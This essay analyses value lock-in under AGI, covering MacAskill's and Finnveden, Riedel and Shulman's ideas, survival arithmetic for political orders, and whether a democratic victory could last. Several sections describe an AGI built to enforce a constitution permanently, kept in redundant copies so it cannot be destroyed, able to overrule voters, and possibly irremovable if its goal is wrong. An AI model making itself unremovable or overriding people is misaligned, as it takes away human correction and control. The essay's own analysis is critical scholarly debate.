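The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks a dictator might eventually need no surveillance. Most future beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents or governments may be able to choose the preferences of human children too. He thinks a dictator's subjects would be more likely to support their ruler sincerely, because somebody had designed them to, than to hate the regime in secret, as in *The Handmaid's Tale*.

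MacAskill also imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. This assumes that the copies would have cooperated. Stalin distrusted almost everybody, so his copies might have distrusted one another too, which could have made the government unstable.

### How AI could preserve a goal

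A more dependable method would give an AI the dictator's goals without his personality. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a complicated set of values exactly, and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Their main condition was that most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself.

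MacAskill summarises the procedure for a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It puts the AGI in charge, or builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making machines that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
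4. It regularly reloads an original copy to check that newer versions, which have gone on learning, still have the original goal.

He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

The storage step is the easiest to believe, because computers can compare copies and repair them. Suppose each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of developing an error at a given position between checks, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong at that position, which has a chance of about three in a trillion.

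Finnveden and his colleagues use "lock-in" more loosely than most people do. They count something as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A society could therefore keep changing after a lock-in, so lock-in in this sense requires much less than an "eternal 1991" does. An American victory over China might count even if the American government later changed beyond recognition, provided the victory had ruled out many other futures.

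In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), the economist Robin Hanson had objected to MacAskill's earlier book on the subject, *What We Owe the Future*. He pointed out that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change, and software decays although it never dies of old age. Immortal beings could also compete with one another forever without any taking over. He thought even a power that ruled the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

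Firms may change partly because their founders leave and nobody can compare the present firm with an exact copy of the original. MacAskill's checking procedure would remove that cause. But an AGI trained in 2030 and reloaded in 5000 would know nothing about the society it had to judge, and teaching it enough to understand that society might change its goals. The procedure also requires makers to give an AI exactly the goal they intend, which nobody can reliably do yet, and a dictator who got this wrong would have created an enforcer he could not remove.

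Supporters of the idea admit some of this. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, which would leave most of it to be settled by later centuries.

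### The arithmetic of survival

If a political order has the same chance *r* of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *r*)*ᵗ*. When *r* is small, its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of collapsing, is about 0.69 ÷ *r* years. At a 1% yearly risk, the half-life is about 69 years, as long as the Soviet Union lasted.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
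|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 1 in 23,000 | Practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years | 37% | Practically none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | 99% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 690,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |

For a free order to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of collapse has to be about 0.7 in a million. No historical record could show that a government was that safe. The US Constitution has been in force for 237 years, but a government with a yearly risk of 0.29%, more than 4,000 times too high, would have an even chance of lasting that long. Most constitutions last for far less time. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated their average lifespan at about 19 years.

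MacAskill has a good reply, which is that the risk need not stay constant. He imagines a world government that can probably keep power for ten years. It uses those years to secure itself for another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The difference this makes is enormous. If each term is twice as long as the last, 17 terms cover about 1.3 million years. With a 4% chance of failure in every term, the chance of surviving them all is

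0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50.

In its first ten years this government would have a yearly risk of about 0.4%, which is no better than the American record suggests. It would reach a million years only because its yearly risk halved with each new term, falling to about one in 16 million by the last. To have a real chance of lasting forever, it would also have to keep reducing the 4% risk it faces in each term.

A dictator can reduce his risk of losing power by using each term to remove whoever might threaten him in the next. An elected government cannot do this without ending democracy. For a democracy to become more durable, the public's ability to remove the government has to become more secure, and the government has the least reason to protect that ability.

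### Protecting the rules without fixing the results

Aschenbrenner defends democracy as a way to correct errors, and quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who defended free speech in 1919 partly because "time has upset many fighting faiths". A coalition that used superintelligence to make its present laws and morals permanent would be acting as if its own beliefs will never need correcting.

One solution is to protect only the rules, making elections, free speech and independent courts permanent and letting voters change everything else. Some constitutions already do something like this. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Its drafters remembered 1933, when the German parliament voted to let Hitler make laws without its approval. The ban has held for 77 years, although another article lets the German people freely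 decide to replace the whole constitution.

But rules can contain moral mistakes too. The US Constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause until then. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have prevented any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states could ratify it, and in 1865 the states instead ratified an amendment abolishing slavery. Supporters of the 1861 amendment saw it as a rule about the division of power between Washington and the states. An AGI that faithfully enforced it would have permanently protected slavery in the states from Congress.

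Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to bind the next. In 1789 he wrote to James Madison that every constitution should expire after 19 years. The average constitution has lasted about that long. Madison replied that a government with an expiry date would be weak, and that each renewal would invite a struggle for power. With superintelligence, such a struggle might end in a permanent dictatorship, which would make Madison's objection much stronger than it was in 1789.

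A compromise would make the basic rules slow to change but not impossible to change. For example, an amendment might need approval in two votes twenty years apart. That would protect a country against a panic or a brief wave of propaganda, but it would also delay the correction of an injustice by twenty years. It would still fail if a majority wanted to end democracy at both votes, because any procedure that lets voters improve the rules also lets them make the rules worse.

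### Who would enforce the rules

Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", so they depend on others to obey them. Amodei suggested in 2024 that AI could monitor courts and police for violations of fundamental rights and so make constitutions "more self-enforcing". An AI that only reported violations to judges and the public would help a democracy without having any power over it. But its reports would achieve little against a president who already ignored the courts.

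An AGI with the power to enforce the constitution could stop such a president, and it might not need much force. If he cancelled an election, his robots could refuse to arrest his opponents. A party that wins 60% of the vote after promising to abolish elections is a harder case. If the AGI lets the party do it, democracy was not permanent, but stopping the party means overruling the voters, and to be sure of succeeding the AGI has to be stronger than any army they could raise.

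A permanent free order would also have to watch everybody, because somebody who wanted to overthrow the constitution could build machines to fight its enforcer. MacAskill's procedure includes surveillance to find such machines. The order would therefore need much of the same equipment as a permanent tyranny, with the very large difference that people living under it could still say what they liked and vote for almost anything. But it would depend entirely on the goal that somebody had once given to a machine, and on how the machine interpreted that goal. The machine might have to decide, for instance, whether a rich party's AI campaigners were persuading voters or brainwashing them.

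MacAskill calls a version of this problem the lock-in paradox. In *What We Owe the Future*, he argued that humanity must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He hoped to protect a long period of debate about what a good society would be, and even considered international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replied that any authority strong enough to do this might freeze the world's values, and that MacAskill had not considered the danger. This objection is very strong against a single world authority but weaker against several countries that each enforce their own rules, because a mistake in one would not bind the rest.

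Several free countries might last without a guardian if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen when people settle other stars, since an attacker would have to cross vast distances. Whoever reached a star first might keep it indefinitely. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every other galaxy within reach would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output, so the first wave of settlement might divide up almost everything. Free societies could survive in such a world, but so could dictatorships that had claimed stars. Easy defence also would not stop a tyrant from taking power inside a free society.

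Countries might also sign treaties for an AGI to enforce. MacAskill thinks both sides might want some of these treaties to avoid the damage of conflict, though inspectors would need to understand an AI's inner workings well enough to know what it was loyal to. A treaty that banned armies loyal to one person would protect democracy within countries as well as between them. But China's army swears loyalty to the Communist Party, so Beijing would be unlikely to sign it.

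### 1991 as a test

The free world has already had one chance to make its victory last. In "The End of History?" (1989), Fukuyama argued that no rival system could still claim to be better for everyone, now that fascism had lost and communism was failing. He did not mean that wars and elections would stop, and he wondered whether boredom in a world without great causes would start history again.

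The columnist Charles Krauthammer made the corresponding claim about power. In "The Unipolar Moment", adapted from a September 1990 lecture, he wrote that the United States was the only superpower and would remain so for decades, with other countries equalling it in "perhaps another generation or so". Most experts had predicted a world of several great powers as soon as the Cold War ended. Krauthammer recalled in "The Unipolar Moment Revisited" that they took his thesis for "either wild optimism or simple American arrogance".

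Two political scientists then disagreed about how long the moment would last. In 1993 Christopher Layne called American dominance an illusion that would end between 2000 and 2010. He argued that other states fear a dominant power and build up their strength against it, and that some of them will always be growing faster than it is. His precedents were France under Louis XIV and Britain in the mid-nineteenth century, which both soon faced new rivals. These precedents are disputable because neither country led its rivals by as much as the United States did in 1991. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the United States was the first sole superpower since the modern system of states began in 1648.

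William Wohlforth replied in 1999 that this lead was too large for other countries to balance. The United States was ahead in military, economic and technological power at once. A country that tried to catch up would alarm its neighbours long before it alarmed Washington, and they would combine against it. He thought American dominance might last as long as the Cold War's division between two superpowers, which lasted more than forty years. The National Interest's *American Ascendancy*, from the late 1990s, also forecast at least four more decades of dominance, "and possibly a great deal longer" if Washington chose the right strategy.

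Layne's dates were wrong, since the United States still accounted for more than 40% of the world's military spending in 2010. But China's economy grew from about 6% of the size of America's in 1991 to more than 60% in 2024, at market exchange rates, a tenfold relative gain, or about 7% a year for 33 years. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued in 2023 that China was still not America's equal, so Wohlforth may prove right about the forty years. Krauthammer's "generation or so" also looks like a good forecast. But even the optimists in this debate were mostly arguing about decades.

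The trade that helped China catch up also made American companies and consumers richer. A democratic coalition with superintelligence would be tempted by similar trade under every new government, and one government that gave in might be enough to let a rival grow. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a January 2025 reply to Amodei, also argued that good models are easy to replicate, so lasting strength depends more on institutions that can use them. It warned that a country with plenty of intelligence but dysfunctional institutions "may not be a superpower for long".

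Supporters of the race can answer that America in 1991 had no technology that helped it stay ahead, whereas AI that improves itself might help its owner do so. That is a fair point, but the same technology would also cause great upheaval. Fukuyama later conceded that history could not end unless science did, because new technology can always change what people want and what governments can do to them. MacAskill likewise expects politics to become much more stable once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. If they are right, a free order could become permanent only after the democracies had survived the greatest burst of invention in history.

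### What a democratic victory would be worth

If a free order could last, its value to a longtermist would depend on how much better it would be than the alternative. A victory for the Chinese Communist Party would not be a victory for 1.4 billion Chinese people, though people who discuss this alternative often speak of "China" winning. Amodei himself makes the distinction, writing that the Chinese people "have no voice in the actions of their government".

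There is little reason to think that Chinese people would build a worse future than Americans if they were free to choose one. Taiwan was a one-party state under martial law until 1987, and in 1996 its people directly elected their president for the first time. In November 2022, crowds in several mainland cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns, and within weeks the government abandoned the policy. The argument against a victory for the Chinese Communist Party is that it might leave people unable to protest even in this way, and the same argument applies to any American government that nobody could remove.

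How much it matters over millions of years which country wins depends on whether people's values would converge if they had long enough to reflect. If they would, the winner's identity matters little, provided it lets people think and then acts on what they conclude. A reformed China and a democratic America would then arrive at much the same future, and the great mistake would be to fix anyone's values before they had finished thinking.

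If values would not converge, the winner's starting point matters far more. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse address this in Forethought's essay series *Better Futures*. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, they see the best possible future as a very narrow target that humanity must deliberately aim at and may well miss. They doubt that most people would come to agree on that target and also care enough to pursue it. They put more hope in bargaining, in which people who care about different things trade so that each gets most of what matters to them. For example, a group that cares only about life on Earth could trade with one that cares only about distant galaxies. But a group could spoil such bargains by threatening to create whatever the others most hate unless they make concessions.

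A democratic victory has the clear advantage of preserving bargaining, since a dictator doesn't need to bargain with anyone. MacAskill adds that moral progress often depends on open debate, where people have to defend their views, while a dictator never has to hear an opposing one. But a free society keeps this advantage only while it stays open to change.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 100 and a mediocre one 10. Suppose also that the chance of reaching the best future is 20% for a free society that keeps arguing about its values, 5% for a free society that makes its present values permanent, and 2% for a permanent dictatorship.

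| Future | Chance of the best outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Free society that stays open to change | 20% | 28 |
| Free society that fixes its present values | 5% | 14.5 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 2% | 11.8 |

The open society is worth 16.2 more than the dictatorship, and the society with fixed values is worth only 2.7 more. By fixing its values to keep its victory safe, a society loses five-sixths of the advantage. Readers who value freedom for its own sake, or who think a permanent dictatorship would be much worse than mediocre, will find a larger difference between the dictatorship and the society with fixed values.

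A free society could make its values permanent without deciding to. MacAskill cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may work similarly. If parents and AI companies could choose what the next generation believed, most would probably pass on their own beliefs without being forced to. People might also alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or their party, and others might feel pressure to do the same to prove their loyalty.

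Democracies today may well be making moral mistakes as serious as slavery was. Many philosophers think factory farming is one, and both democracies and dictatorships practise it on an enormous scale. If AI systems can suffer, how we treat them may be another. A coalition whose citizens all sincerely approved of these practices, and had designed their children to approve of them too, could hold fair elections for a million years without ending them.

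The two kinds of victory differ most in their worst outcomes. MacAskill thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. An immortal ruler of this kind might do far worse than create a mediocre future, such as by torturing his enemies for entertainment. A future like that could be worse than no future at all, so making it slightly less likely might be worth more than everything in the table. Preventing it requires that no single person, in Beijing or in Washington, ever gets that much power, but it does not require anyone to know which values are right or to make a particular constitution permanent.
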